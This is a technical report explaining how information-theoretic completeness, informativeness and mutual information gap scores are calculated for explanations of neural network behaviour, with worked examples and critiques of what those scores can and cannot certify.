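# What information-theoretic completeness scores certify about explanations of model behavior

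## What do these scores measure, and what would it mean to certify an explanation?

A neural network computes its output through millions or billions of arithmetic steps, and nobody can read the reason for an output directly from them. Researchers therefore use explanations, which are shorter descriptions derived from the network or its input and offered as the reason for the output. An explanation can be a set of concepts, a set of internal features, or a few sentences of text.

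*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two research teams that studied the same algorithmic task and produced explanations of the same model that both looked valid but proposed contradictory mechanisms. Other explanations have seemed plausible at first but turned out to match nothing inside the model.

Many of the scores used to compare explanations measure how much information an explanation carries about known concepts or about the model's output. The best known are completeness, which has more than one meaning; informativeness, which measures how well one can predict the known concepts from a network's internal values; and the mutual information gap, which measures how much more information the most informative of those values carries about a concept than the second most informative.

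### Information in bits

The unit of measurement goes back to Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Shannon starts with entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable before anyone observes it. For outcomes with probabilities p, the entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p, and the base-2 logarithm makes the unit a bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0.

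Suppose a clerk tosses a fair coin in another room and reports the result over a poor telephone line, so that 1 report in 100 arrives wrong. A listener who hears "heads" is now 99% sure of heads. Some doubt remains, and the same formula gives its size: −(0.99 log₂ 0.99 + 0.01 log₂ 0.01), or 0.081 bits. This remainder, averaged over all the reports that might arrive, is the conditional entropy of the coin given the report. Mutual information is the difference between the doubt before and the doubt after:

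I(coin; report) = H(coin) − H(coin | report) = 1 − 0.081 = 0.919 bits.

Shannon uses the same numbers for a stream of binary symbols and explains that the answer is not 0.99 because the listener does not know which reports are wrong. If half the reports are wrong, the listener would be right just as often by tossing their own coin, so the mutual information is zero.

If the line reverses every report, the mutual information between the report and the coin is a full bit, because a listener who knows about the fault can swap heads and tails. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, not whether the report is true. It is also symmetric. The report carries as many bits about the coin as the coin does about the report, so the number doesn't show which causes the other.

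Two properties of mutual information matter below. The first is that processing cannot add information. If a second clerk relays the first clerk's reports and makes a mistake 1 time in 100, the information the listener receives falls from 0.919 bits to about 0.860, and no further processing of the relayed reports can raise it again. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) write this property as I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R)) for any function c in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, which means that anything computed from R contains at most as much information about T as R does. An explanation computed purely from a network's internal numbers therefore cannot carry more information about the output than those numbers do.

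The other property is that an invertible recoding, one that can be undone exactly, leaves mutual information unchanged. The proof applies the inequality twice, once to the recoding and once to its reversal. Pimentel and colleagues applied this property to BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers. They concluded that if no two words in context receive the same list, one can in principle recover the sentence from the lists, so the lists contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. *Conditional probing* (2021) gives the example of an encrypted document, which has the same mutual information with the document's topic as the plain version does.

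Most people would still prefer the plain version. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) accepts the theorem but calls it very unintuitive in practice, since processing so often makes data more useful. The theorem seems unintuitive because mutual information measures what a reader with unlimited skill could extract, regardless of the effort required. Much of the trouble with information-based scores comes from ignoring that effort.

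### Representations, units, concepts and probes

For each input, a network computes lists of numbers on the way to its output. Each list is called a representation, and each number in it is called a unit. (Papers also use the terms codes, latents, features or neurons.) A concept is a labeled property of the input that a unit may encode. *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) gives face size, hairstyle, eye color and facial expression as examples for pictures of faces. Researchers who study disentangled representations call concepts "factors" and aim to train networks that encode each factor in a separate unit.

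Two networks can hold the same information but divide it differently among their units. Suppose the concepts are two independent fair coins, A and B. One network stores A in its first unit and B in its second. The other also stores A in its first unit, but its second unit records only whether the coins differ. Each representation can be computed from the other, so both hold the full 2 bits. In the second network, however, neither unit alone carries any information about B, and recovering it requires both. Scores computed one unit at a time will therefore place the two networks far apart, while a score computed from the whole representation with a capable enough decoder will be the same for both.

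The reader is usually a probe, a small model trained to predict a concept from a representation. The researcher runs labeled inputs through the network, records the representations, trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. Pimentel and colleagues show that the probe's errors give a lower bound on the mutual information between representation and concept. They conclude that researchers should always use the best-performing probe, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound. The older advice was to keep probes simple, because a powerful probe might learn the task by itself and reveal little about the network. Eastwood and Williams note that a linear probe can extract only what the representation encodes explicitly, so the score depends on the choice of probe.

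Measured values can also violate the theorems. When Pimentel and colleagues predicted Turkish parts of speech from word vectors, they measured 0.36 bits of remaining uncertainty with BERT and 0.23 with fastText, a simpler set of vectors that ignores context. The fastText vectors could in principle be computed from BERT's, so the true uncertainty with BERT cannot be higher than with fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the reversal to the difficulty of fitting good probes on finite data.

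Before scoring explanations of a language model, researchers often apply a sparse autoencoder. This second network rewrites the model's activations, its internal numbers for an input, as a much longer list of units, of which only a few are active at once, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. Researchers hope that each unit will stand for one recognizable concept. Ayonrinde and Jaburi include sparse autoencoders among the four methods they analyze, and report that researchers have already tried using the units for practical tasks such as making a model unlearn something or building robust classifiers. Because the rebuilding is imperfect, the list can lose information that was in the activations, but it cannot add any.

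### Three meanings of completeness

"Completeness" has at least three technical meanings in this literature, and a high score under one implies little about the others.

Eastwood and Williams use "completeness" to mean that a single unit captures each concept. This sense can be called DCI completeness, after their framework of disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. A concept scores 1 if only one unit contributes to predicting it and 0 if every unit contributes equally. To test the measure, they rendered 200,000 images of a teapot, varying two viewing angles and three color values, and trained four kinds of model with ten units each. With the more flexible of their two probes, the generative model InfoGAN scored 0.87 and principal components analysis, a classical linear technique, scored 0.52. A variational autoencoder, another generative model, scored lower than InfoGAN on completeness,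 at 0.75, but its units were more informative, since the probe predicted the concepts from them with an error of 0.09, against 0.13 for InfoGAN's.

A low value is not always a fault either. The horizontal viewing angle is circular, so a single unit of the usual kind cannot represent it accurately, and several units in these models came to resemble sines and cosines of the angle. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) mention in *DCI-ES* that other researchers call the same property compactness, which is arguably the better word. The score's definition does not involve any decision that a model makes.

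*On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) defines a set of concepts as complete if it is sufficient to recover the model's prediction. This is output completeness. The method reduces an input to its scores on the chosen concepts, uses a small trained network to map those scores back into a middle layer of the model, and runs the rest of the model from there. The completeness score is the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that remains. An information-theoretic version would use bits instead of accuracy, but the same idea applies directly.

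A completeness score can change abruptly. In their example, the input is a row of fair coin tosses, and the model's output depends on whether the number of heads is odd or even. An explanation that includes every toss has a completeness of 1, but omitting any one toss reduces it to 0, because the remaining tosses leave odd and even equally likely.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components responsible for some behavior, and it is complete if it includes every component that does the task. The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how the language model GPT-2 small finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. The paper traced this behavior to 26 attention heads, components that move information between word positions.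 With the other attention heads replaced by average values, the circuit kept 87% of the margin by which the full model scores the right name above the other one.

That result does not show whether the 26 heads are all the heads involved. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical circuits in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the answer. An explanation that covered only one circuit would reproduce the model's behavior perfectly but omit the other. GPT-2 small showed similar redundancy. When the researchers disabled all the heads that copy the right name to the output, the margin fell by only 5%, because other heads began copying it instead.

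They therefore tested completeness by disabling the same heads in the circuit and in the full model and checking whether the two still behaved alike. The circuit passed when they chose the heads at random or by type, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads for which the gap between circuit and model was 87% of the model's original margin. Oddly, the definition also allows an incomplete circuit to become complete when a component is removed, as Niels and Iván showed with an example on the forum LessWrong.

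From here on, this report discusses DCI completeness and output completeness, which differ even in the two-coin example. If a model stores A and B in separate units and outputs A, its DCI completeness is perfect, but an explanation that mentions only B has an output completeness of zero.

### What a certificate would require

A score's value certifies a claim if the claim must hold, with stated confidence, whenever the score has that value. This is stricter than requiring that high scores and true claims tend to occur together. In the coin example, a mutual information of 1 bit certifies that a listener who knows how the line behaves can recover every toss, because no uncertainty is left. It does not certify that the reports are correct, since a line that reverses every report gives the same score.

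Certification in this sense is possible for neural networks, at least small ones. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They turned explanations of how it works into formal proofs that its accuracy on a simple task cannot fall below a given level. They built 102 proof strategies and checked that the proofs transferred across 151 training runs with different random seeds. More faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. A valid proof of this kind guarantees its bound, and completeness scores should be held to the same standard.

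A reader who sees a high score might hope that it certifies any of four claims:

- Someone who has only the explanation can predict the model's output. Output completeness comes closest to measuring this directly.
- The explanation contains the right concepts, and not some scrambled mixture of them. Eastwood and colleagues prove a result of this kind for perfect DCI scores, on conditions that include having exactly as many units as concepts.
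- Changes to the model will have the effect that the explanation leads one to expect. Mutual information alone is a poor guide to this, being symmetric: the report carries information about the coin, but altering the report does not turn the coin over.
- The explanation leaves out nothing dangerous. This is the claim that a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, would most need. It is also the hardest to get from an average. If a model misbehaves on 1 input in 10,000, the question of whether it will misbehave on the next one amounts to about 0.0015 bits, and an explanation with no bearing on that question gives up almost nothing in its score.

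## How are completeness, informativeness and the mutual information gap calculated?

Calculating any of these scores requires inputs labeled with their concepts. Researchers usually generate the inputs, as Eastwood and Williams did with their teapots, because they then know the labels exactly. They record every unit's value for each input and make a table with a row for each unit and a column for each concept. Each cell holds a number for how strongly that unit relates to that concept. The scores differ in how they calculate these numbers and how they reduce the table to a single figure.

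### The three DCI scores

Eastwood and Williams get their numbers from probes. They train one probe for each concept, which predicts the concept from all the units together, and then check which units the probe relies on. They tried two kinds of probe:

- Lasso is linear regression with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. The importance of a unit is the absolute size of its weight.
- A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts inputs by a series of thresholds, such as whether unit 4 is above 0.7. The importance of a unit is the share of the thresholds that concern it.

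The matrix R has one row for each of the L units and one column for each of the K concepts, and the entry R_ij is the importance of unit i for concept j. Each column is scaled to sum to 1, so each entry becomes the unit's share of the credit for predicting that concept.

Disentanglement comes from the rows. It is high if each unit matters for only one concept. The researcher divides each row by its own total, which gives shares P_ij, and computes

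D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_K P_ij.

The sum is the negative of the shares' entropy. Because the logarithm has base K, this entropy is 1 when a unit matters equally for all K concepts and 0 when it matters for just one. D_i is therefore 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. The overall score is the average of D_i weighted by each unit's total importance, so units that predict nothing hardly affect it.

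DCI completeness is the same calculation on the columns, with base L:

C_j = 1 + Σ_i R_ij log_L R_ij.

The overall score is the plain average over concepts. The entropy in these two formulas measures only how evenly the credit is spread, not uncertainty about any input as in Shannon's coin example.

Informativeness is calculated from the probe's prediction error, without using the table. The original version was the error itself, so lower was better. Eastwood and colleagues later redefined it as 1 minus the error, so that 1 is best. Comparing results from different years therefore requires checking which version each one uses.

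DCI completeness does not measure how good the predictions are, so the three scores only make sense together. Because every column adds up to 1, a concept that the network barely encodes counts as much as one that it encodes perfectly. If a single unit carries a little information about a concept and no other unit carries any, the concept scores 1.

The scores also depend on the probe. The teapot scores in the previous section came from the random forest. With lasso, InfoGAN's completeness drops from 0.87 to 0.72, and the ranking on informativeness reverses, with InfoGAN's error (0.23) now lower than the variational autoencoder's (0.37).

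### A worked example

One can also fill the table with mutual information, which Dang-Nhu (2021), in *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations*, lists as a standard alternative to the importances of a probe. Suppose a representation has three units, there are two concepts with an entropy of 1 bit each, and the units carry the following amounts of information in bits:

| | Concept 1 | Concept 2 |
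|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Unit 3 | 0 | 0.5 |

Units 1 and 3 each relate to one concept, so each has a disentanglement of 1. Unit 2 has shares of 0.2/0.7 and 0.5/0.7, or 0.29 and 0.71. The entropy of these shares is 0.86, so unit 2's disentanglement is 1 − 0.86, or 0.14. The three units account for 40%, 35% and 25% of the total, so overall disentanglement is 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.14 + 0.25 × 1, or about 0.70.

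Completeness uses a base-3 logarithm. The shares for concept 1 are 0.8, 0.2 and 0, which give an entropy of 0.46 and a score of 0.54. Concept 2 is split evenly between two of the three units, which gives an entropy of 0.63 and a score of 0.37. The average score is about 0.46.

The table does not determine informativeness. Suppose concept 2 is a fair coin toss, and unit 3 shows the result on half of the inputs and stays blank on the others, so it carries 0.5 bits. If unit 2 shows the result on the same half, the two units together still carry only 0.5 bits. If unit 2 shows the result on the other half, they carry the full bit, and a good probe can predict every toss. The table, disentanglement and completeness are the same in both cases.

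The choice between a probe and mutual information matters most when units carry information in combination. In the second two-coin network of the previous section, only the two units together reveal B. With mutual information, the column for B contains only zeros, which cannot be converted into shares. A random forest uses both units, and if it assigns them equal importance, B's completeness is 0 and A's is 1, for an average of 0.5.

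### The mutual information gap

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, wanted a score that needed no probe, because they found scores based on classifiers ad hoc and sensitive to their settings. Their table contains the mutual information between each unit and each concept. For each concept k, they take the unit a that carries the most information about it and the unit b that carries the second most, and divide the difference by the concept's entropy:

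MIG = (1/K) Σ_k [I(z_a; v_k) − I(z_b; v_k)] / H(v_k).

Here z is a unit and v is a concept. A unit can't carry more information about a discrete concept than the concept's entropy, so the score lies between 0 and 1. In the worked example, the gap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for concept 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for concept 2, so MIG, the average of the two gaps, is 0.30.

Chen and colleagues considered simply averaging the highest values, which would give 0.65 in the example, but they preferred to subtract the second-highest value for two reasons. The first is that the gap penalizes rotated representations. If the concepts are the horizontal and vertical positions of a point, and the units record its position along the two diagonals instead, each unit carries a fair amount of information about both concepts, and an average of the highest values would still be fairly high. But the two units are equally informative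 about each concept, so the gap is 0. The second reason is compactness, since a concept that one unit reliably encodes doesn't need to be encoded by any other.

A MIG of exactly 1 means that, for every concept, one unit determines its value completely and no other unit on its own carries any information about it. Below 1, the score mixes how much information the best unit carries about a concept with how much the second-best unit carries. Dividing every cell of the worked example by ten leaves the shares unchanged, so DCI disentanglement and completeness stay at 0.70 and 0.46, but MIG falls from 0.30 to 0.03.

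MIG does not test whether a unit encodes only one concept, despite the title of the paper that introduced it, because it only compares cells within the same column. If one unit with four possible values stores both coins and the other units store nothing, MIG and DCI completeness are both 1, but disentanglement is 0. *FAVAE* (2019), a paper on learning from sequences, reports that with simple data and strong regularization, all the concepts collected in a single unit and MIG became large. Its experiments excluded such cases.

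The same name also covers several calculations. A variational autoencoder gives each unit a mean and a spread, from which it draws a value at random. Chen and colleagues used the drawn values, while *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) uses the means, sorted into 20 bins over 10,000 inputs. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) reports both and finds the expected drop when the random noise is included. (How the bins and the number of inputs distort the estimate is a subject of its own, which a later section takes up.)

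Changing the denominator can affect the score much more. *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) divides the gap by the sum of all units' mutual information with the concept instead of by the concept's entropy. If one unit carries 0.01 bits about a 1-bit concept and no other unit carries any, the original formula gives 0.01 and this one gives 1. A reader who sees only "MIG" in a table therefore has to check the formula to tell a nearly useless unit from a perfect one.

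### Copied units and long lists of units

When each concept has one perfect unit and MIG is 1, adding an exact copy of every unit lowers MIG to 0, because the best and second-best units for each concept are then tied. The representation has lost no information, and any probe can still recover every concept.

A disguised copy does not lower MIG. Suppose the representation of the two coins has one unit for A, one for B, and a third that records whether they differ. The third unit alone carries no information about either coin, so MIG remains 1. But the second and third units together determine A, so deleting the unit for A would not remove A from the representation. This makes a disguised copy more troublesome than a plain one for anyone who hopes to erase a concept by deleting its unit.

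DCI completeness also falls when units share a concept, by an amount that depends on the total number of units, L. If two units share the credit for a concept equally and the rest get none, the score is 1 − 1/log₂ L. That is 0 with 2 units, 0.70 with 10 units (as in the teapot experiment), and about 0.93 with 16,384 units. The score rises with L even though the concept always occupies two units, because it is measured relative to the worst case, in which credit is spread evenly over all L units.

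Dang-Nhu noticed the opposite effect when scoring models that divide a picture into a few slots, one for each object. With so few slots, the logarithm lowers the score so much that he considers 50% decent. For reference, he gives a score of 57% for an object that depends equally on two of six slots, although the formula gives 61%.

A wide representation raises the score. With 16,384 units, a concept spread evenly over 128 of them still has a completeness of 0.5. Completeness therefore cannot be compared between a small representation and a large one, such as a sparse autoencoder, which often has tens of thousands of units. Converting the score back into a number of units avoids the problem. L raised to the power 1 − C_j gives the number of equally important units that would produce the same score, which is 2 for the first example and 128 for the second.

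### Repairs: DCI-ES and InfoMEC

*DCI-ES* adds two scores, explicitness (E) and size (S), to the original three. Explicitness addresses the problem that InfoGAN and the autoencoder changed places when the probe changed. Eastwood and colleagues train a series of probes of increasing capacity, such as forests with deeper and deeper trees, and plot the error of each. They then measure the area between this curve and the lowest error it reaches, and compare it with the area of a triangle:

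E = 1 − area / [½ (κ_max − κ_min)(ℓ_base − ℓ_best)].

Here κ is the capacity of the probe, ℓ_base is the error of a probe that ignores the representation, and ℓ_best is the lowest error possible. Suppose the trees range from depth 1 to depth 5, ℓ_base is 1, and the error is 0.4 at depth 1, 0.1 at depth 2 and 0 from depth 3 on. The area under the curve is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 and the area of the triangle is 2, so explicitness is 1 − 0.30/2 = 0.85. Explicitness would be 0 if the error fell in a straight line from 1 to 0 over the whole range.

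A perfect explicitness of 1 means that the weakest probe does as well as any stronger one, even if they all do poorly. A representation that contains no information also scores 1, because added capacity can't improve on guessing. One therefore has to read explicitness alongside informativeness.

The two scores distinguish cases that DCI alone would not. In one test, Eastwood and colleagues mixed the true concept values so that every unit contained a nearly equal blend of all of them. With neural networks as probes on photographs of a robot arm, disentanglement was 0.13 and completeness 0.22, but informativeness and explicitness were both 1.0, because a linear probe can undo the mixing. With random forests, which split on one unit at a time, explicitness fell to 0.72. Across 30 representations, explicitness had a correlation of 0.96 with how well linear probes performed on other tasks, while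 disentanglement and completeness correlated much more weakly.

Size is the number of concepts divided by the number of units. It is reported because larger representations often score better on the other measures. On the robot-arm photographs, which have seven concepts, an autoencoder with 5 units had an informativeness of 0.75 and an explicitness of 0.74. One with 500 units reached 1.0 and 0.93, with a size score of 0.01.

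*DCI-ES* also extends disentanglement and completeness to probes that have no natural measure of importance. It does this with SAGE, which credits each unit with its contribution to prediction accuracy. But the scores still depend heavily on the choice of probe. For the raw pixels of the robot-arm photographs, which are clearly not disentangled, disentanglement was 0.22 with a neural network and 0.84 with a random forest.

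Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, started from MIG instead. Their InfoMEC consists of three scores: modularity (InfoM), explicitness (InfoE) and compactness (InfoC). Modularity corresponds to DCI's disentanglement and compactness to its completeness. Both use a table of mutual information divided by each concept's entropy. For compactness, they divide the highest value in each concept's column by the column's total, average over concepts, and rescale the result so that the lowest possible value is 0:

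InfoC = (mean of highest/total − 1/L) / (1 − 1/L).

Modularity is the same calculation on the rows, with K in place of L. In the worked example, InfoM is 0.81 and InfoC is 0.475.

They prefer this ratio to the gap because the gap ignores every unit ranked below the second. If three units carry 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 bits about a concept, the gap is 0.4. If the third unit carried nothing, the gap would stay at 0.4, but the ratio would rise from 0.60 to 0.75. The ratio also behaves better than DCI completeness in wide representations. For a concept split evenly over two units, InfoC is 0 with 2 units, 0.44 with 10 and 0.50 with 16,384, so it levels off instead of approaching 1 as DCI completeness does.

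Hsu and colleagues first remove inactive units. A continuous unit is inactive if its range is less than a twentieth of the largest range. The remaining units all count equally toward modularity, so a unit that carries 0.001 bits about each of two concepts lowers InfoM as much as one that carries 0.5 bits about each. DCI would give the first unit almost no weight. In a sparse autoencoder, most units have nothing to do with the few labeled concepts, and such units could easily dominate the result.

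InfoE measures how much of the uncertainty about each concept a linear model can remove using all the units. In the second two-coin network, InfoE is 0.5 because a linear model can read A but not B. A more capable probe would recover both coins.

Compactness and modularity conflict when there are more active units than concepts. If every unit carries information about exactly one concept, at least two units must share a concept, and that concept is not compact. Hsu and colleagues gave every model twice as many units as concepts. On pictures of simple colored shapes, their method had a modularity of 0.95 and a compactness of 0.55, while an earlier method, β-TCVAE, had 0.61 and 0.62. If twelve units encoded six concepts, with the information about each concept split evenly between two units, modularity would be perfect but compactness would be only 0.45.

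They resolve the conflict by ranking compactness "a distant third" behind modularity and explicitness. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024), which adopts their scores, also puts modularity first. Compactness, which is called completeness in DCI and is mainly what MIG measures, is therefore the property these researchers care about least. A low value may only mean that the network had more units than it needed.

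### MIG in a language model: AlignSAE

In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) applied MIG to a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2. They trained the autoencoder in the usual way, then continued training with labels so that each of a few reserved units, called slots, would respond to one concept. The other 10,000 or 100,000 units remained free to encode everything else.

In the first task, GPT-2 answered questions about 1,000 invented people, and the concept was the type of fact requested, one of six, such as a birth date or a university. In the second, it followed chains of two relations between people, drawn from a list of 20. For comparison, the researchers trained a standard autoencoder of the same design without labels. They also tried to change the model's answers by boosting a different slot, for example to make it answer a question about someone's birth date with their university.

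| | Single facts (6 concepts) | Chains of two relations (20 concepts) |
|---|---|---|
| MIG, AlignSAE | 0.173 | 0.035 |
| MIG, standard autoencoder | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| Most active slot is the right one | 100% | 100% |
| Boosting another slot gives the matching answer | 85% | 7.86% |

(The abstract gives 94.8% for the last figure in the first task, but the main experiments report 85%.)

A MIG of 0.173 seems hard to reconcile with slots that identify the concept every time. If six concepts were equally common and treated as yes-or-no labels, and each slot were on only for its own concept, MIG would be 0.93. With 20 concepts, it would be 0.99. Having more concepts therefore does not by itself lower the maximum, and Yang and colleagues' explanation that 20 concepts are harder to tell apart seems inconsistent with the perfect identification.

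The likely reason is that MIG measures each slot separately, while accuracy depends on comparing them. Suppose all six slots rise and fall together from one question to the next, but the right slot is always slightly higher than the others. Picking the highest slot then works every time, although the value of any one slot carries little information. The part of the training that ties slots to concepts depends only on the differences between slots, so it would not remove this shared movement.

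A low MIG can also have the opposite cause. If every slot took a different value for each of the six concepts, each slot alone would identify the concept perfectly, and the gap would be 0. The paper reports only the gap, so a score of 0.173 could be 0.173 minus 0, or 1 minus 0.827. It also doesn't specify how the researchers estimated the mutual information or coded the labels. The coding affects the score because, if they treated the concept as a single variable with six values, ideal on-off slots would all carry the same 0.65 bits about it, and MIG would be 0.

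The comparison between the two autoencoders is more useful than the values. If both went through the same calculation, training with labels made one slot stand out from the next for each concept. The effect was fairly even across the six single-fact concepts, which ranged from 0.146 to 0.192. The standard autoencoder's score of 0.000 doesn't show that it lacks the information, because Yang and colleagues expect it to spread each concept over many units, and even two good copies would produce the same score. Their claimed improvement of "9–∞×" is calculated by dividing by a number that rounds to zero.

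AlignSAE's MIG also doesn't rule out copies of a supervised slot among the free units. Yang and colleagues describe the calculation as covering the supervised slots, so a free unit that duplicated one would not change the score. Their training penalizes covariance between slots and free units, which discourages simple copies but not disguised ones.

MIG and the success of boosting both fell sharply between the two tasks, while slot accuracy stayed at 100%. Two tasks on one small model with synthetic data are too few to tell whether the two drops are related. The drop in MIG may reflect a weakness that accuracy didn't show, but Yang and colleagues attribute the failed boosts to changing the model at only one word position, when the second answer in a chain depends on information from many earlier positions.

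## What does a high score guarantee about predicting the model's output?

DCI completeness and MIG relate units to labeled concepts, so a network can score well on both even if its output depends on something nobody labeled. Output completeness compares the explanation with the output. Researchers calculate it from accuracy or from information measured in bits.

### Completeness as a share of accuracy

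Yeh and colleagues use accuracy. In their method, each concept is a direction among the activations of a middle layer, and an input's score on a concept is the extent to which its activations point in that direction, ignoring values below a threshold. If g is the small network that turns these scores back into activations, the completeness score is

η = (A_g − a) / (A_f − a),

where A_f is the accuracy of the full model, A_g is the best accuracy that any g can achieve, and a is the accuracy of random guessing. In practice, they train a single g with 500 hidden units, so the measured A_g may fall short of the best possible.

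One test used a network that labels film reviews as positive or negative with 0.9 accuracy. Four concepts, two that mostly match criticism and two that mostly match praise, had a completeness of 0.97. If random guessing is right half the time, A_g was about 0.888.

Both accuracies measure agreement with the true labels, not with the model's output. The full model was wrong on 10% of the reviews, and the version that ran from the four concepts on about 11.2%. The two versions could therefore disagree on anywhere from 1.2% of the reviews, if their errors overlap as much as possible, to 21.2%, if their errors never overlap. The score is 0.97 in either case, and even a score of 1 would allow disagreement on up to 20%. The score could also exceed 1, because g is trained on the true labels and might correct some of the model's mistakes.

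Yeh and colleagues also divide the score among the concepts using Shapley values, a rule from game theory that averages what a concept adds to every possible set of the other concepts. In theory, the shares add up to the completeness score. For the film reviews, the shares are 0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141. These add up to 0.90, but the completeness score is 0.97, so at least some of these figures must be approximate.

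### Comparing with the model instead of the labels

In *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024) replace the true label with the model's output. In their example of a loan decision, whether the borrower later repaid is irrelevant to whether their profession influenced the model. One of their experiments shows why the change matters. They trained a logistic regression and a random forest on the same labeled photographs, and both reached 87% accuracy. But among the photographs each model classified as cats, the forest's more often showed a tail, torso or leg, and the regression's more often showed an eye.

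With this change, they prove a simple formula for the case of one yes-or-no concept c and a yes-or-no output h, both coded as +1 and −1. The best achievable agreement with the model is

S = ½ + ½ Σ_ℓ |E[h | c = ℓ]| · P(c = ℓ),

where ℓ is +1 or −1 and E[h | c = ℓ] is the average output when the concept has that value.

Suppose 60% of loan applicants have a job, and the model approves 90% of them and 20% of the rest. With approval coded as 1 and rejection as −1, the average output is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for applicants with a job and 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 for the rest. S is therefore ½ + ½ (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.86. This equals the accuracy of guessing "approved" for everyone with a job and "rejected" for everyone else, which is right for 54% + 32% = 86% of applicants. If chance is one half, completeness is 0.72. These numbers can be found by counting, without training g.

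The formula takes an absolute value, so the direction of the relationship doesn't matter. If the model rejected everyone with a job and approved everyone else, "has a job" would score 1, just as the telephone line that reverses every report carries a full bit.

The formula also shows that the score measures whether a concept is sufficient for predicting the output, not whether it is necessary. If a model recognizes all kinds of cats, knowing that a picture shows a Persian cat is sufficient to predict the answer "cat", but the model gives the same answer for other breeds. An older method, TCAV, measures how sensitive the model's prediction is to small movements in the direction of a concept. Feng and colleagues show that TCAV comes closer to measuring necessity under certain conditions.

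Accuracy is misleading when one output is much more common than the other. If a model answers "no" to 99% of inputs, someone given an unrelated concept can still match 99% of its answers by always guessing "no". This concept's completeness is 0.98 if the formula's "random guessing" means tossing a coin, but 0 if it means always guessing the more common answer. Yeh and colleagues want the lowest possible score to be 0, which requires the second reading.

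### Completeness in bits

The information-theoretic version divides the mutual information between the explanation E and the model's output Y by the entropy of the output:

I(E; Y) / H(Y) = 1 − H(Y | E) / H(Y).

The score is the share of uncertainty about the output that the explanation removes. An unrelated concept scores 0 even if the model gives the same answer most of the time.

Bits also measure information that doesn't change the best guess. Suppose a concept is present in 2% of inputs, and the model answers "yes" to 40% of those inputs and to 0.2% of the rest. The best guess is "no" whether or not the concept is present, so knowing about the concept doesn't improve accuracy. But that knowledge removes about half of the uncertainty about the answer, for a score of 0.51.

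In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and sorted their metrics into 41 groups. The accompanying online catalogue from DFKI, a German research center, lists mutual information between explanation and output as a metric. According to the catalogue, a high value indicates that the explanation is both correct and complete, because mutual information is symmetric.

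The argument about correctness doesn't hold. Symmetry means that one number describes both directions, not that the explanation has passed two tests. An explanation that states the output and then gives ten false reasons for it scores 1, because anyone who has it can read off the output. (A later section discusses explanations that give away the answer.)

### Written explanations and highlighted words

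Zhu and Rudzicz (2023), in *Measuring Information in Text Explanations*, treat an explanation as the receiving end of two communication channels. One channel runs from the input to the explanation, and they call its mutual information relevance. The other runs from the output to the explanation, and they call its mutual information informativeness. (This is not the informativeness of the DCI scores.)

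The researchers tested both measures on pairs of sentences labeled by whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. The explanations were either words that people had highlighted or short reasons that ChatGPT wrote after being given the label. Language models turned each explanation into a list of 1,024 or 1,536 numbers. To estimate the information about the label, the researchers used V-information, which counts only the information that a chosen family of predictors can use.

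The results were surprisingly low. With numbers from the language model RoBERTa, ChatGPT's texts carried 0.032 nats (0.046 bits) of information about the label. Three equally common labels would have an entropy of 1.58 bits, so the score would be about 0.03. With OpenAI's numbers, the estimate was slightly negative, although true mutual information can't be negative.

A person could presumably recover the label from most of these texts, since ChatGPT wrote them to justify it. Zhu and Rudzicz suggest that the numbers in each list are highly correlated and so carry less information than the list's length implies. But even a heavily correlated list of 1,024 numbers can hold 1.58 bits. It seems more likely that the conversion to numbers or the predictor lost information that was in the text.

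The labels also came from the dataset, so the experiment measured information about the right answer rather than any model's decision. Informativeness only partly reflected the quality of the reasoning. Zhu and Rudzicz had another language model rate the explanations, and its ratings of their reasoning accounted for only 16% to 21% of the variation in informativeness with OpenAI's and RoBERTa's numbers.

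*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) applies the normalized score to the narrower question of whether a model's answer came from its training or from a passage in its prompt. In one example, a football club has its headquarters in Newport, but the passage puts it in Ankara. The researchers recorded the source of the model's answer, then measured how much of the uncertainty about the source disappears once you know the five highest importance scores that an explanation method gives to words in the passage.

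Four methods were tested on five models with up to 7 billion parameters. When the passage contradicted what the model had learned, the best method, which removes one word at a time and measures the effect, typically eliminated about 20% of the uncertainty. Two widely used methods, integrated gradients and attention weights, eliminated about 9%. When there were two contradictory passages and the question was which one the model had used, the best result was about 25%.

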